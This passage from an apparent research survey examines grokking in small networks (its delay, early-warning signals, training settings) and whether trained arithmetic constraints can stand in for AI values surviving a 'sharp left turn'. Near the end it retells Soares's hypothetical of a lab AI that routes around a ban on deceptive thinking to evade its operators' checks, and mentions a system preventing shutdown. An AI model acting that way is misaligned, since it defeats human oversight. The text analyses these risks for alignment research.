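Networks that the researchers left alone moved towards the same subspace. At the start, about 13% of the embedding, measured by the squares of its entries, lay in the right subspace, as expected by chance. The median was 55% at the grokking step and 91% at the end of training. The networks also learned a simpler pattern early in the wait. At step 10,000, 96% of the structured part of their output depended only on whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps. This pattern is real, but it leaves 60 possible answers,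 so it cannot raise accuracy above one in 60, which looks almost the same on a plot of test accuracy as having learned nothing.

To test whether the movement sets the length of the delay, Jeong and colleagues paused five runs at step 5,000 and rotated their embeddings towards the right subspace. This cut the delay by a factor of 2.2, and the same rotation at step 30,000 cut it by a factor of 1.4. This is good evidence that the networks build up to the jump gradually, but only on tasks with this kind of algebraic structure. Knowing the right subspace is also not enough to predict when the jump will happen, since the twenty runs differed almost sixfold in how long they took.

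Another internal change, a fall in the effective rank of the weight matrices, turned out to come too late to explain the jump. Effective rank measures how many independent directions a matrix relies on, so a matrix that used ten directions equally and no others would have an effective rank of 10. It is lower after grokking, and some researchers had proposed that a pressure towards low rank causes grokking. But in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the effective rank of one of the main weight matrices began to fall during the rise in test accuracy, and it fell fastest about 900 steps after the onset, whether the onset came early or late.

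They also forced low rank on networks from the start by writing a weight matrix as the product of two thinner ones. This factoring changes the speed of training by itself, so they used factored networks with no rank limit as controls. Limiting the main matrix to 32 directions barely changed the onset of grokking, which came at step 14,350 on average against 14,100 for the controls, and tighter limits made grokking later or less reliable. Limiting the embedding to between 8 and 32 directions stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking, although a finished network needs only about 8 there. Low rank is therefore a sign that a network has grokked, but imposing it does not make grokking happen sooner. The experiment did not test whether a low parameter norm helps cause grokking, so it does not rule out the circuit-efficiency theory of Varma's group.

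*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) reports a much longer lag. The embedding kept compressing for 10,000 steps or more after the network had generalized, and in a simple network its effective rank at the onset was three to five times its final value. Adding layer normalization, a common component, to a transformer reduced the share of the compression complete at the onset from 87% to 25%. This is a further reason to keep checking a constraint after the onset.

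### Signals that come before the onset

Because the preparation is slow, it may be possible to see the jump coming. The most informative of the available signals generally require the most prior knowledge of the task.

Computing Nanda's restricted and excluded losses requires the key frequencies of the finished network. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, used a signal that requires knowing only the structure of the task. It counts how many hidden units share a frequency. For multiplication, the frequencies are visible only when the answers are listed in a special order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and in that order multiplying numbers amounts to adding their positions. In all 60 networks trained on multiplication, the signal crossed its threshold earlier with the special order than with the ordinary one. Someone who did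 not know the right order would often have seen the signal only after the network had grokked.

Golwala's ILDR, short for inter/intra-class distance ratio, does not require the structure of the task, but it does require test questions with known answers. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, groups test questions by their correct answer and looks at the network's internal activity just before the output layer. The ratio compares the distance between groups with the spread within each group:

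ILDR = average squared distance between group centers / average squared distance from a question to its group center

The ratio rises when the network starts to treat questions with the same answer alike. Golwala set a warning to trigger when the ratio reached 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs of multiplication modulo 97, the warning came an average of 950 steps before the onset, give or take 250, while the weights' overall size fell about 450 steps after the onset.

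Part of that lead is the length of the climb, because Golwala, like Mehendale and Chopra, dates the onset to when test accuracy reaches 95%. In a separate test with five runs, accuracy 200 steps after the flag was between 32% and 37% in three runs, 7% in another and 99% in the last. Guessing would give about 1%, so watching test accuracy would probably have given a similar warning in most of these runs. Accuracy also varied so much between runs that the flag can't be used to predict how long the rest of the rise will take. The lead was much longer on the task of combining rearrangements, where the flag came at step 5,400 and the onset at step 20,200, though that was a single run. When the network trained on 40% or 50% of the data, the flag gave no advance warning.

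*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) evaluates a signal that needs no test questions. The network is trained for one step on batch A and then one on batch B, and the two steps are repeated in the opposite order from the same starting weights. The two orders lead to different weights if the slope of the loss varies nearby. The signal, called the commutator defect, is the distance between the two results divided by the product of the two step sizes. It rose before the onset in 11 of 12 runs that grokked a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and in all 15 that grokked a task of tracking how deeply brackets are nested.

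In the slowest runs, the commutator defect rose after only 3 to 10% of the time to grokking. Such a long lead has limited value as a warning, because anything that happens early in training will come before a late event. Sivasankar found that memorization also came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, on average by a wider margin than the frequency signal. The frequency signal also poorly predicted when a network would grok, with a rank correlation of only 0.18 between the two times. Sivasankar withdrew an earlier claim that the signal was a causal precursor of grokking.

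A useful warning sign must also give few false alarms. Mehendale and Chopra tested a measure of how closely a network's weights resemble waves of a single frequency. It rose before most onsets of grokking, but it also rose in all seven transformers that never grokked. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports false-alarm rates along with lead times, but its final test has only five runs that grokked and twelve that did not.

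The signals compare as follows:

| Signal | What one must know or have | Timing and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the right subspace (Jeong and colleagues) | The full answer table | Increases during the wait; only for tasks with the right algebraic structure |
| Restricted and excluded loss | The finished network's key frequencies | Change before the onset; no use while a run is still going |
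| Shared frequency among units (Sivasankar) | The structure of the task | Usually before the onset; barely predicts its date |
| ILDR (Golwala) | Test questions with answers | About 950 steps before the onset; no lead with plentiful data |
| Commutator defect (Xu) | Training examples only | Before the onset, sometimes by most of the run |
| Effective rank (Mehendale and Chopra) | The weights only | Steepest fall after the onset |

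*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) scored warnings in 466 grokking runs as one would score weather forecasts. Under familiar conditions, one monitor gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay. The warning time collapsed when Howe changed the training method so that the size of the weights stayed fixed. Another signal, which needed no labels, seemed at first to give 34,200 steps of warning but then raised false alarms in new runs.

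Howe had more success with small language models, forecasting when they would form an induction head, a component that finds an earlier copy of the current word and predicts what followed it. A simpler component that attends to the previous word forms first. Its appearance predicted the induction head a median of 975 steps ahead, in runs where the induction head formed between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The forecasts also held up in new runs with settings Howe had not used to develop the method. In an artificial language where the simpler component was useful for another reason, it raised false alarms in all ten runs that could not develop an induction head. Combining this signal with a measure of the model's behavior removed the false alarms.

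### Comparison with the sharp left turn

The sharp left turn does not require a sudden jump, despite its name. Krakovna and colleagues treat one as optional, and the definition on the Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page does not include speed. Speed matters most for the claim that people will be unable to intervene. Grokking offers only weak support for that claim, since a rise that takes 3,000 steps is easy to notice with frequent tests.

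Hidden groundwork would make a sharp left turn harder to prepare for, though the turn does not require it either. Grokking is a closer analogue in this respect. In the rearrangement task, test accuracy stayed near chance for tens of thousands of steps while the embedding moved towards the right subspace. A developer who judged a larger model only by its scores could likewise conclude that an ability was absent when most of the groundwork was in place. This supports the worry about capabilities, but it provides no evidence that alignment would fail, because none of these experiments gave the networks a constraint to keep.

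Grokking research is most helpful for detecting abilities someone already has in mind. A developer worried about a particular skill could write test questions for it and watch a measure such as ILDR, or look for a simpler component that tends to form first. Howe points out that most abilities of concern have no known precursor, and that large developers train a model once, without comparison runs in which the ability cannot form. Those developers would therefore have no good estimate of the false-alarm rate. The commutator defect can be measured without test questions or a known precursor, but a rise in it would not show which ability was forming or whether it was dangerous.

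Golwala's experiments also tested whether a warning leaves time to act. In three runs, Golwala cut the weight decay to a tenth of its value for 500 steps when the warning appeared. The average grokking step rose from 5,567 to 16,267. Developers could delay a transition this way only if they knew which training pressure was causing it, as researchers do for modular arithmetic.

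## How much does grokking depend on the training settings?

Weight decay is only one of the training settings that affect when a network groks, and some of them determine whether it groks at all.

### Weight decay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers on half of the addition problems modulo 97, with ten random seeds for each strength of weight decay. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, ran a similar test with transformers four times as wide, training on a fifth of the problems with three seeds. The table shows the average step at which the narrower networks grokked, and the average delay between memorization and grokking for the wider ones.

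| Weight decay | Narrower networks, half the table | Wider networks, a fifth of the table |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 grokked | 0 of 3 grokked |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10, step 12,700 | 3 of 3, after 203,000 steps |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10, step 3,150 | 3 of 3, after 35,000 steps |
| 1 | 10 of 10, step 2,100 | 3 of 3, after 44,000 steps |
| 2 | 3 of 10, step 43,700 | 3 of 3, after 65,000 steps |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 3, after 24,000 steps |

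Stronger weight decay makes the jump happen earlier, until it is too strong for the network to build up the large weights that memorizing requires. The two studies found different limits, so the limit probably depends on the width of the network and the amount of data. The delay also varied a lot between seeds in the wider networks. When Manir and Rupa ran five seeds with a weight decay of 5, the average delay was 51,000 steps, about twice the average for the first three.

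Truong and colleagues derive a formula for the delay. After memorization, weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and λ is the strength of the weight decay. The parameter norm therefore shrinks exponentially until it reaches the size of a generalizing solution. The time this takes is

delay = C × (1 / ηλ) × log(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²)

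where θ_mem stands for the weights at memorization, θ_post for the weights after grokking, and C for a constant that the theory does not fix. If weight decay acts alone, C is one half, because the squared norm shrinks twice as fast as the weights themselves.

In the networks that added modulo 97, the squared norm fell from 4,297 to 307 on average, a ratio whose natural logarithm is 2.64. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the formula gives a delay of ½ × 1,000 × 2.64, or about 1,320 steps. The measured delay was 950. Across 49 runs with seven moduli, the correlation between the predicted and measured delays was 0.91.

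The formula is less accurate when other things change. After memorization, multiplication modulo 97 took 3.5 times as long to grok as addition, although the logarithm of the norm ratio was only 21% larger. Cutting the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 should have made grokking about 20 times slower, but the average grokking step rose from 840 to 100,350, a factor of about 120. The formula also leaves out the time the generalizing circuit takes to form. When Truong and colleagues used their theory at the moment of memorization to forecast the delay, their forecasts were off by 35% on average.

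### Optimizer

The optimizer is the rule that uses the slope of the loss to change the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to the slope. AdamW divides by the recent size of the slope, so its steps stay about the same size even when the slope is small.

This difference determines how much weight decay a network can tolerate. With a weight decay of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, Truong and colleagues got grokking in all five runs with AdamW and in none with SGD. Under SGD, weight decay pulled the weights almost to zero before the network memorized anything. But SGD can produce grokking with weaker weight decay. Manir and Rupa used SGD to train four-layer networks without attention, and all three grokked at a weight decay of 0.001. At 0.002, none could memorize the training set. The best weight decay for their transformers, which used AdamW, was 5,000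 times as large as the best for these networks.

The optimizer can also move the weights suddenly. Bertolotti and Cazzola describe the slingshot, a pattern that Vimal Thilak and colleagues reported in 2022. After a network has fitted its training set, the loss keeps making the last layer's weights grow, until the loss surface is so steep that a step overshoots, the loss spikes, and the weights jump to a different point. Test accuracy often rises around these spikes. But networks have also grokked without slingshots, and Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, saw slingshots in networks that never grokked.

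The survey also covers a proposal by Lucas Prieto and colleagues (2025) that rounding errors may lengthen the delay too. The softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Computers usually store these numbers with about seven significant digits, so adding 0.00000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the right answer's logit is about 17 points ahead of a rival's, the rival's share of the sum is rounded away in the same way. When this happens for all the rivals, the computed loss is zero and learning from that question stalls. Storing the numbers more precisely shortens the delay, as does removing the part of each weight update that only makes the logits larger.

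Another way to speed up grokking is to amplify the slowly changing parts of the gradient before the optimizer uses it. Manir and Rupa report that Jaerin Lee and colleagues (2024) made grokking more than 50 times faster this way, which suggests that a weak but steady pull moves the network towards the generalizing solution.

Batch size, the number of examples the network sees at each step, also matters because smaller batches make training noisier. *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (Luo, Gagné and colleagues, 2026) derives how the norm at memorization depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. In the theory and in experiments with large batches, the norm first falls and then rises as the learning rate increases. The delay formula starts from that norm, so this is a second way the learning rate affects the delay.

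### Initialization and output scale

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues explain grokking without weight decay. A network can fit its training set while its weights stay very close to their starting values w₀. Its output f for an input x is then approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

where ∇f(w₀, x) lists how strongly the output responds to each weight at the start. These responses are the network's features. In this lazy regime, training only changes how the network combines its random initial features. In the rich regime, the weights move far enough to change the features themselves. Grokking occurs when a network first fits its training set lazily and learns useful features later.

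Multiplying a network's output by a constant α controls how lazy the network is. If α is 100, the network needs only a hundredth of the internal change to move its output by the same amount, so it can fit the training set with its features almost unchanged. Large initial weights have a similar effect.

The simplest example is a network learning the square of one hidden combination of D input numbers. The number of training examples it needs is proportional to D² if the network is lazy and to D if it learns features. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 examples for the lazy network and 100 for the one that learns features. Between those two amounts, a network that starts out lazy can fit its training set first and generalize later, once its features line up with the hidden combination. With fewer examples it never generalizes, and with more it generalizes without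 a delay.

Kumar's group tested the idea by changing α while keeping the size of the initial weights fixed. The delay grew with α, both in this example and in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, where it almost disappeared at α = 0.15. Lowering α also removed grokking from a network that classified handwritten digits. Earlier studies had linked grokking to large initial weights, and this result suggests that large weights mattered because they made the networks lazy.

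This account does not predict how long the delay will last, and Bertolotti and Cazzola point out that it explains little about what makes a network generalize after it leaves the lazy regime. The account of competing circuits covers that later stage, and the two are compatible.

### Training examples

Power's group and others found that more data shortens the delay. Tian and colleagues showed that the choice of examples matters too. They trained a small transformer to add modulo 97 on half of the addition table, and with a random split, it grokked. They then changed the split so that each sum and its reverse, such as 5 + 8 and 8 + 5, were always in the same set, either training or test. The network, the optimizer and the number of examples stayed the same, but test accuracy stayed low across ten runs with different seeds and splits.

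A random half of the table includes at least one version of about 75% of the distinct sums, while the mirrored split includes only 50%. A network that has learned that order doesn't matter can answer many test questions from their mirror images in a random split, but not in the mirrored split. Grokking gradually returned when Tian and colleagues reduced the share of pairs they kept together from 100% towards 70%.

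But the number of distinct sums cannot be the whole explanation, because Manir and Rupa's transformers grokked on a random fifth of the table, which covers only about 36% of the distinct sums. The networks with the mirrored split might have generalized with longer training or a different weight decay.

Tian and colleagues explain their result with low-loss regions, each of which is the set of all weight settings where the loss on given examples is below some threshold. The training set defines one region and the test set another. A network that has only memorized is in the first region but outside the second, and it groks when it later reaches the overlap. If the regions coincide, any network that fits the training set also fits the test set, so no delay is possible. Tian and colleagues therefore call the mismatch between the regions the primary cause of grokking and treat weight decay, the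 learning rate and initialization as secondary, because these only affect the path the network takes.

The first part of this is close to true by definition, since a network can't fit the training questions and fail the test questions unless the regions differ. The idea is more useful for predicting which datasets will produce a delay, but the evidence for that is indirect because nobody can measure the regions' size. Tian and colleagues instead trained networks on powers modulo 1,997 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. As they enlarged the range of input numbers from 97 to 1,997, runs that only memorized disappeared and runs that generalized at once became more common, though none of these runs grokked.

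More data does not always speed up learning. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) reports that small transformers trained to fill in a table of scores for matching two strings of letters generalized in the fewest updates with a medium-sized training set. Larger sets made them slower. For three-digit multiplication, extra data sped up learning at first and then made little difference. The paper suggests that small samples contain accidental regularities that help a network find some rules.

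### Model size, depth and activation function

Song and Ye found that a network groks only if it can store the answers and memorizes them faster than it generalizes. Their networks could store about 0.785 bits per weight. Half of the division table modulo 97 contains 4,656 answers of about 6.6 bits each, so a network needs roughly 39,000 weights to store them.

Song and Ye also tested their comparison of the two speeds under other settings. In the main experiments, consistent grokking began at a size about 32% below the size at which memorization became as fast as generalization. The link held when they varied the weight decay, the learning rate and the data fraction, but the gap changed, so each new setup needs its own calibration. They had too few usable results to tell whether the link holds for different initial weights and depths.

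Manir and Rupa studied depth in networks without attention. Four of five two-layer networks grokked, none of the four-layer networks did, and three of five eight-layer networks did. Manir and Rupa conclude that deeper networks need components that stabilize training, which only the eight-layer networks had. But the eight-layer networks were also twice as wide. In another experiment, all five four-layer networks grokked with a larger width, a higher learning rate and weaker weight decay. The four-layer networks therefore failed because of a particular combination of settings, not depth alone.

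The activation function, which each unit applies to its input before passing on the result, made a similar difference. In the setup where the four-layer networks grokked, networks with the smooth function GELU grokked after 45,600 steps on average, and those with ReLU, which has a sharp corner, after 196,800. In the earlier setup, no network with GELU grokked, but two of five with ReLU did. Manir and Rupa also tracked the weights in one GELU run and one ReLU run with the same weight decay. The typical weight size at grokking was almost the same, 0.0236 with GELU and 0.0219 with ReLU, but the ReLU network took more than three times as long to reach it. This fits the idea that grokking begins when the weights have shrunk to a certain size, though two runs are weak evidence.

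### Does grokking need regularization?

Bertolotti and Cazzola report that researchers disagree about whether weight decay is necessary. Nanda's group got no grokking without regularization, and both weight decay tests above found none at the lowest strengths. Truong and colleagues also prove that a delay can occur only if the memorizing solution has a larger norm than the generalizing one. In 15 runs on an odd-or-even task like the one Pearce and colleagues used, the norm rose after memorization and there was no delay. But their proof assumes weight decay, so it does not apply to training without it.

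The failures at weak weight decay may also come from stopping too early. At a strength of 0.01, the delay formula gives about 100,000 steps for the narrower networks, but Truong and colleagues stopped after 15,000. By then weight decay alone would have reduced the squared norm by about a quarter, and the norm had fallen by a fifth when squared. These runs look like slow versions of the ones that grokked. Manir and Rupa allowed 400,000 steps, but their transformers needed 203,000 at a strength of 0.1, so they might have needed about two million at 0.01.

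Grokking can occur without weight decay. Kumar's group trained a network with one hidden layer to add modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no regularization, and it grokked while its parameter norm increased. The survey also cites a study that found grokking even when a penalty pushed the weights to grow.

In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) offer a way to reconcile these results. They trained networks to add modulo 97, using penalties other than weight decay. One was on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which drives many of them to zero. Another favored weight matrices of low rank. Both produced grokking, and the delay grew as the penalty or the learning rate got smaller. With the first penalty, the ordinary parameter norm rose while the network generalized.

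Their theory divides training into two phases. The network first fits the training set while staying close to its starting weights. The penalty then slowly moves it towards solutions with the property the penalty favors, over a time proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength). The network generalizes if the solutions that generalize have that property. When the task was to recover a list of numbers that were mostly zero, weight decay alone did not lead to generalization, but the penalty on absolute values did. Shallow linear networks needed that penalty to recover such lists, but deep ones recovered them without any penalty because training them already favors sparse solutions.

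Weight decay is therefore one of several pressures that can move a network from memorizing to generalizing. In the standard experiment, with a transformer, AdamW and about a third of the addition table, weight decay is still needed in practice, because without it the network may not generalize within any feasible training time. Kumar's network trained under much easier conditions, on 90% of a table with only 529 entries and with a loss that compared its outputs to fixed target values.

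### What this means for testing constraints

The experimenter can choose when the jump occurs. In tests by Truong and colleagues, lowering the weight decay from 1 to 0.1 moved the average grokking step from 2,100 to 12,700, which would leave much more time to train a constraint. Using a small network or a small output scale could provide a comparison network that learns the same task with little or no delay.

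But the same settings also affect the constraint. Suppose training no longer includes examples of the constraint, and some of the weights that hold it do nothing else. At a weight decay of 1, about 1,000 steps pass between memorization and the jump, and such a weight shrinks to about 37% of its size. At 0.1, about 12,000 steps pass, and it shrinks to about 30%. Weaker weight decay therefore delays the jump but removes about as much of the constraint before it. If the constraint had disappeared by then, comparing networks with different weight decay would not show whether the new circuit had displaced it or weight decay had removed it.

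Changing the output scale could affect how well a learned constraint lasts as well as when the jump comes, because a constraint that a lazy network learns probably depends on small changes to its initial features. The proposed experiment's rule, to give no answer whenever the first number is 7, also conflicts with the symmetry of addition. The network would have to refuse 7 + 20 but answer 20 + 7, and the mirrored split suggests that networks rely on this symmetry to generalize.

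The sharp left turn is not supposed to depend on choices like these, because Soares's attractor well draws in systems from many kinds of training. The solution that Manir and Rupa's networks learned resembles such a well more than the delay does. The networks that grokked modular addition used a few waves to represent the numbers, whatever their activation function and whether or not they had attention. Five frequencies held about 75% of the structure of the embedding in the networks without attention and 98.5% in the transformer. The settings affected the timing of this solution much more than its general form. If a constraint survived at one strength of weight decay and failed at another, the result would be evidence about weight decay more than about Soares's forecast.

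## Can a rule about arithmetic answers stand in for a value or goal?

A network that adds numbers has no values, so a constraint trained into it can only resemble a value. How closely it does so depends partly on the kind of constraint. An experimenter could build a constraint into modular addition in at least five ways, shown here for addition modulo 113 with an extra output symbol, "refuse".

| Constraint | Example | Contrasting example |
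|---|---|---|
| Individual exceptions | 40 + 9 → 71, a wrong answer picked at random | 41 + 9 → 50, as usual |
| Ban on inputs: refuse when the first number is below 11 | 5 + 60 → refuse | 60 + 5 → 65 |
| Ban on outputs: refuse when the sum is below 11 | 100 + 20 → refuse, because the sum is 7 | 100 + 30 → 17 |
| Rule switched on by a flag symbol | flag, 100 + 20 → refuse | no flag, 100 + 20 → 7 |
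| Preference between two allowed answers | 100 and 20 → 7, the sum, which early training favors | 100 and 20 → 80, the difference, which also counts as correct |

Power and colleagues tested individual exceptions by replacing the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with answers from other equations. Every network still reached 100% training accuracy, and up to 1,000 exceptions did little to hinder generalization. But an exception for 40 + 9 has no bearing on any other pair. A value is supposed to apply to new cases, so exceptions are a poor substitute for one, whatever weight decay later does to them.

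Networks can also learn rules that switch between operations depending on the input. Power's group trained networks on an operation that divides if the second number is odd and subtracts if it is even, and the networks generalized. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) used an extra input bit to select either x + y or x² + y² modulo 61. The learner was a kernel machine, which predicts by comparing a new input with its training inputs and involves no neural network. It grokked addition first and the sum of squares later.

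A rule triggered by a flag can generalize suddenly at a different time from ordinary addition. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026), a transformer with a separate output layer for each of three operations grokked addition at step 17,900, multiplication at step 24,800 and x² + y² at step 30,500. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) also reports staggered generalization in transformers trained on two or three operations at once. A flag that means "refuse" requires no calculation, so it should work on new pairs right away. A flag that means "subtract instead" requires the model to learn subtraction, and a researcher who tested it just after the model grokked addition might wrongly conclude that the rule had failed when it only needed more training. Training on subtraction may also change when the model groks addition, since *Towards Empirical Interpretation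 of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that mixing similar operations promotes grokking.

The preference between two allowed answers comes closest to what Soares calls a free parameter. After the early training, the experimenter can base the loss on the total probability of the two answers. A network that gives the sum 0.9 and the difference 0.1 then has the same loss as one with those numbers reversed. If the network still favors the sum after the jump, its early training may be the reason. Addition may also be easier to learn, since Power and colleagues found that symmetrical operations tend to need less data. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter would have to train other networks to favor the difference.

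### Bans on inputs and bans on outputs

Suppose a network trains on 30% of the table. A ban on first numbers below 11 and a ban on sums below 11 each cover 1,243 of the 12,769 pairs, so about 373 training pairs have the label "refuse" under either ban. The bans differ in what a network must work out to follow them on a new pair.

To follow the ban on inputs, the network needs only the first symbol. The symbol 5 comes first in about 34 training pairs, all labeled "refuse", so the network can learn to connect it with refusal. With that connection, the network correctly refuses 5 + 60 even if the pair was not in the training set and the network can't yet add.

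The network needs the sum to apply the ban on outputs. Each first number gives a banned sum with exactly 11 of the 113 possible second numbers, and vice versa, so neither number alone helps predict whether the sum is banned. Before the jump, the network can memorize which training pairs to refuse, but it can't tell which unseen pairs are banned. If it refused unseen pairs as often as training pairs, it would refuse about 10% of the banned ones and 10% of the allowed ones.

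A rule to refuse a sum probably wouldn't even carry over to the same sum in reverse order. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) measured how often a network gives the same answer to a + b and b + a. Under standard training, the network did not follow this symmetry until it grokked. Penalizing the network for scoring the two orders differently made it generalize sooner.

Some tasks are exceptions, because a network can learn a cruder pattern long before the full rule. In the rearrangement task studied by Jeong and colleagues, the networks learned early whether an answer took an even or an odd number of swaps, so a ban on even answers might work on unseen pairs before the jump. The answers in addition modulo a prime don't divide into groups like this, so it is a cleaner setting for a ban on outputs.

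*Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) describes learning as a mixture of three types of pattern, and the constraints fit these types well. A ban on inputs is like a "heuristic" pattern, which is learned quickly and generalizes well. Individual exceptions are like an "overfitting" pattern, which is also learned fairly quickly but generalizes poorly. A ban on outputs is like a "slow-generalizing" pattern, and so is addition itself.

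The two bans therefore test different parts of Soares's forecast. An experimenter can confirm that a ban on inputs works on unseen pairs, wait for the network to grok, and check whether the ban still holds. This tests whether a transition destroys a property the system already had. A ban on outputs starts as a list of memorized refusals. After grokking, the network can solve thousands of new pairs, and the experimenter can check whether it refuses those with banned answers. This tests whether the constraint generalizes as far as the ability does.

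The constraints in Soares's OpenMind story differ in a similar way. A system can recognize a character its operator has designated by looking at it, as a network can recognize a banned first number. But to keep its impact low, a system has to work out the consequences of its actions, so a ban on outputs is a better comparison for that constraint. The comparison with shutdown is only partial, since a capable system could also act to prevent an operator from ever reaching the switch.

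A network that fails to add a banned pair has not necessarily kept the ban. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 in a setting known to produce grokking, but left a square block of the table out of training. It concluded that even a network that groks may need to see similar cases to apply the rule. If later training omits every sum that starts with a number below 11, the network might answer 5 + 60 with a wrong number, having lost the ban without learning to add the pair. The problem may be smaller here, because the symbols 0 to 10 would still appear as second numbers. The experimenter could also ignore the "refuse" symbol and check which number has the highest score. If it is 65, the network can add the pair, even if it refuses to answer.

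### What a constraint shares with a value

Developers give a model a value indirectly, by supplying examples and letting training find weights that fit them. A network learns an arithmetic ban the same way, and the examples of the ban are also consistent with several rules. The experimenter thinks of the banned first numbers as those below 11, but the network receives only eleven arbitrary symbols. If the experimenter left 6 out of the refusal examples, the network's training would do little to make it refuse 6 + 60. Even a network that has grokked does not place 5 and 6 side by side. On the five circles in the network that Nanda's group analyzed, they are between 45 and 166 degrees apart.

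The ban can also conflict with the main rule. A network that adds well will tend to answer 5 + 60 with 65 unless something in it favors refusal more strongly.

Whether breaking the ban would count as pursuing the wrong goal depends on the definition. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines that failure by behavior, for any kind of learning. In new situations, the model has the abilities it needs for the intended goal, but its behavior fits some other goal. A network that can both add and refuse, but answers 5 + 60 with 65, would meet this definition because its behavior fits the goal "answer every sum".

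*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets a stricter standard, requiring that the system still act in a goal-directed way. It tested this in a small grid world by comparing how well a system's movements could be explained by treating it as an agent heading for a goal or as a device responding to inputs. A system that kept walking to the goal's old location counted as an agent with the wrong goal, while one that had lost its ability to navigate did not count as an agent. An adding network outputs one symbol and stops, so it has no path to judge and is naturally described as a device.

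*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes goals as internal to the system. In its simplest case, a system plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the result of each action and one that predicts the reward for that result. If the first part fails in new situations, the system becomes less capable, but if only the second fails, it stays capable and pursues the wrong thing. A ban on certain arithmetic answers slightly resembles this, because one part of the network computes the sum and another must determine whether to report it.

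*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that nobody can conclusively show that any known case of goal misgeneralization involves a learned goal, because observers see only the system's behavior. The arithmetic network also has an advantage over larger systems here, since researchers could look for the part that produces refusals and remove it to check what it does.

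### What the network lacks

Soares expects a capable system to have incentives that "cut against your alignment patches", but a network that adds has no such incentives. In another post, *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares illustrates how such an incentive might work by imagining an AI system that designs experiments for a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it to shut down any line of thought that resembles deception. The system notices that long instructions lead to long delays. The delays happen because human operators check the instructions, but the training stops the system from thinking about the checks.

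A part of the system that deals with stalled work then translates the problem into an abstract graph, as it does for strategy games and network routing. The system searches the graph and finds a plan to send about a dozen small requests first and the long one on a particular weekday. The prohibition never blocks the plan because it does not apply to graphs. Soares calls the details implausible but expects real systems to show the same general pattern.

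Part of this story carries over to arithmetic. A constraint tied to one way of representing a problem may have no effect on another, and refusals stored for particular pairs may not affect the scores that an addition circuit produces. But the laboratory system gets around the prohibition because the delay interferes with its objective, and it can search for a plan because it has a model of the operators. The adding network starts afresh with every question, so it has no future to plan for. It also has no representation of its training and no objective that the constraint obstructs.

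Only the loss and weight decay change the network's weights. The loss maintains the constraint if training still includes refusals for banned pairs, and removes it if training labels those pairs with their true sums. If training includes no banned pairs, weight decay and disturbance from the new circuit can still weaken the constraint. None of these pressures grows because the network becomes more capable, whereas in Soares's argument a better planner finds more ways in which a constraint hinders it. An experimenter could imitate an incentive by gradually adding true sums for banned pairs, but the pressure would come from labels chosen in advance. A constraint that survived grokking would therefore not be evidence against Soares's argument about incentives.

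The network also has no incentive to protect the constraint. *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* argues that shallow trained properties would break during the turn but a real goal would last, because a system that understood its own training would defend the goal against change. The post's main evidence is that human values survived the rise of civilization, even though people stopped serving evolution's "goal" of reproductive success. Commenters disputed this, pointing out that people 500 years ago burned cats for entertainment. If the post is right, an arithmetic ban can represent only shallow properties, and researchers would learn little from its failure about systems with goals of their own.

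### Testing generalization without an agent

The claim that alignment techniques stop working during the transition does not assume that the model has an incentive to resist them. A change in the model's mechanism might be enough to make them fail, and a network that groks goes through such a change without having a goal.

A reviewer of Soares's post on LessWrong, an online discussion forum, describes how a network could lose its alignment during training, and suggests that the transition might resemble grokking. Early in training, the network may be a loose collection of habits that together roughly serve some goals. A more coherent agent would perform better, so training moves the network towards one. But the agent stores its goals differently, and training favors any coherent agent that performs well, whether or not it shares the earlier goals.

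Arithmetic can reproduce this only if later training doesn't enforce the constraint. If the training set still includes refusals, training requires the new circuit to respect them, so the reviewer's mechanism is absent. The experiment would be closer to the argument if later training left out the banned pairs or accepted either of two answers.

Soares also uses a comparison that doesn't involve an agent, in which the development of arithmetic removes earlier arithmetic errors. Grokking is a literal version of this, since an addition circuit corrects the wrong answers that a memorizing network gives to unseen questions. But the examples that installed a ban counted refusal as correct, so getting better at addition would not in itself remove it.

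The argument for testing systems without agency is convincing when the question is whether a constraint carries over to a new mechanism. It doesn't apply to whether a system would work against its constraints, which Soares's forecast also includes.

### Could grokking produce an inner optimizer?

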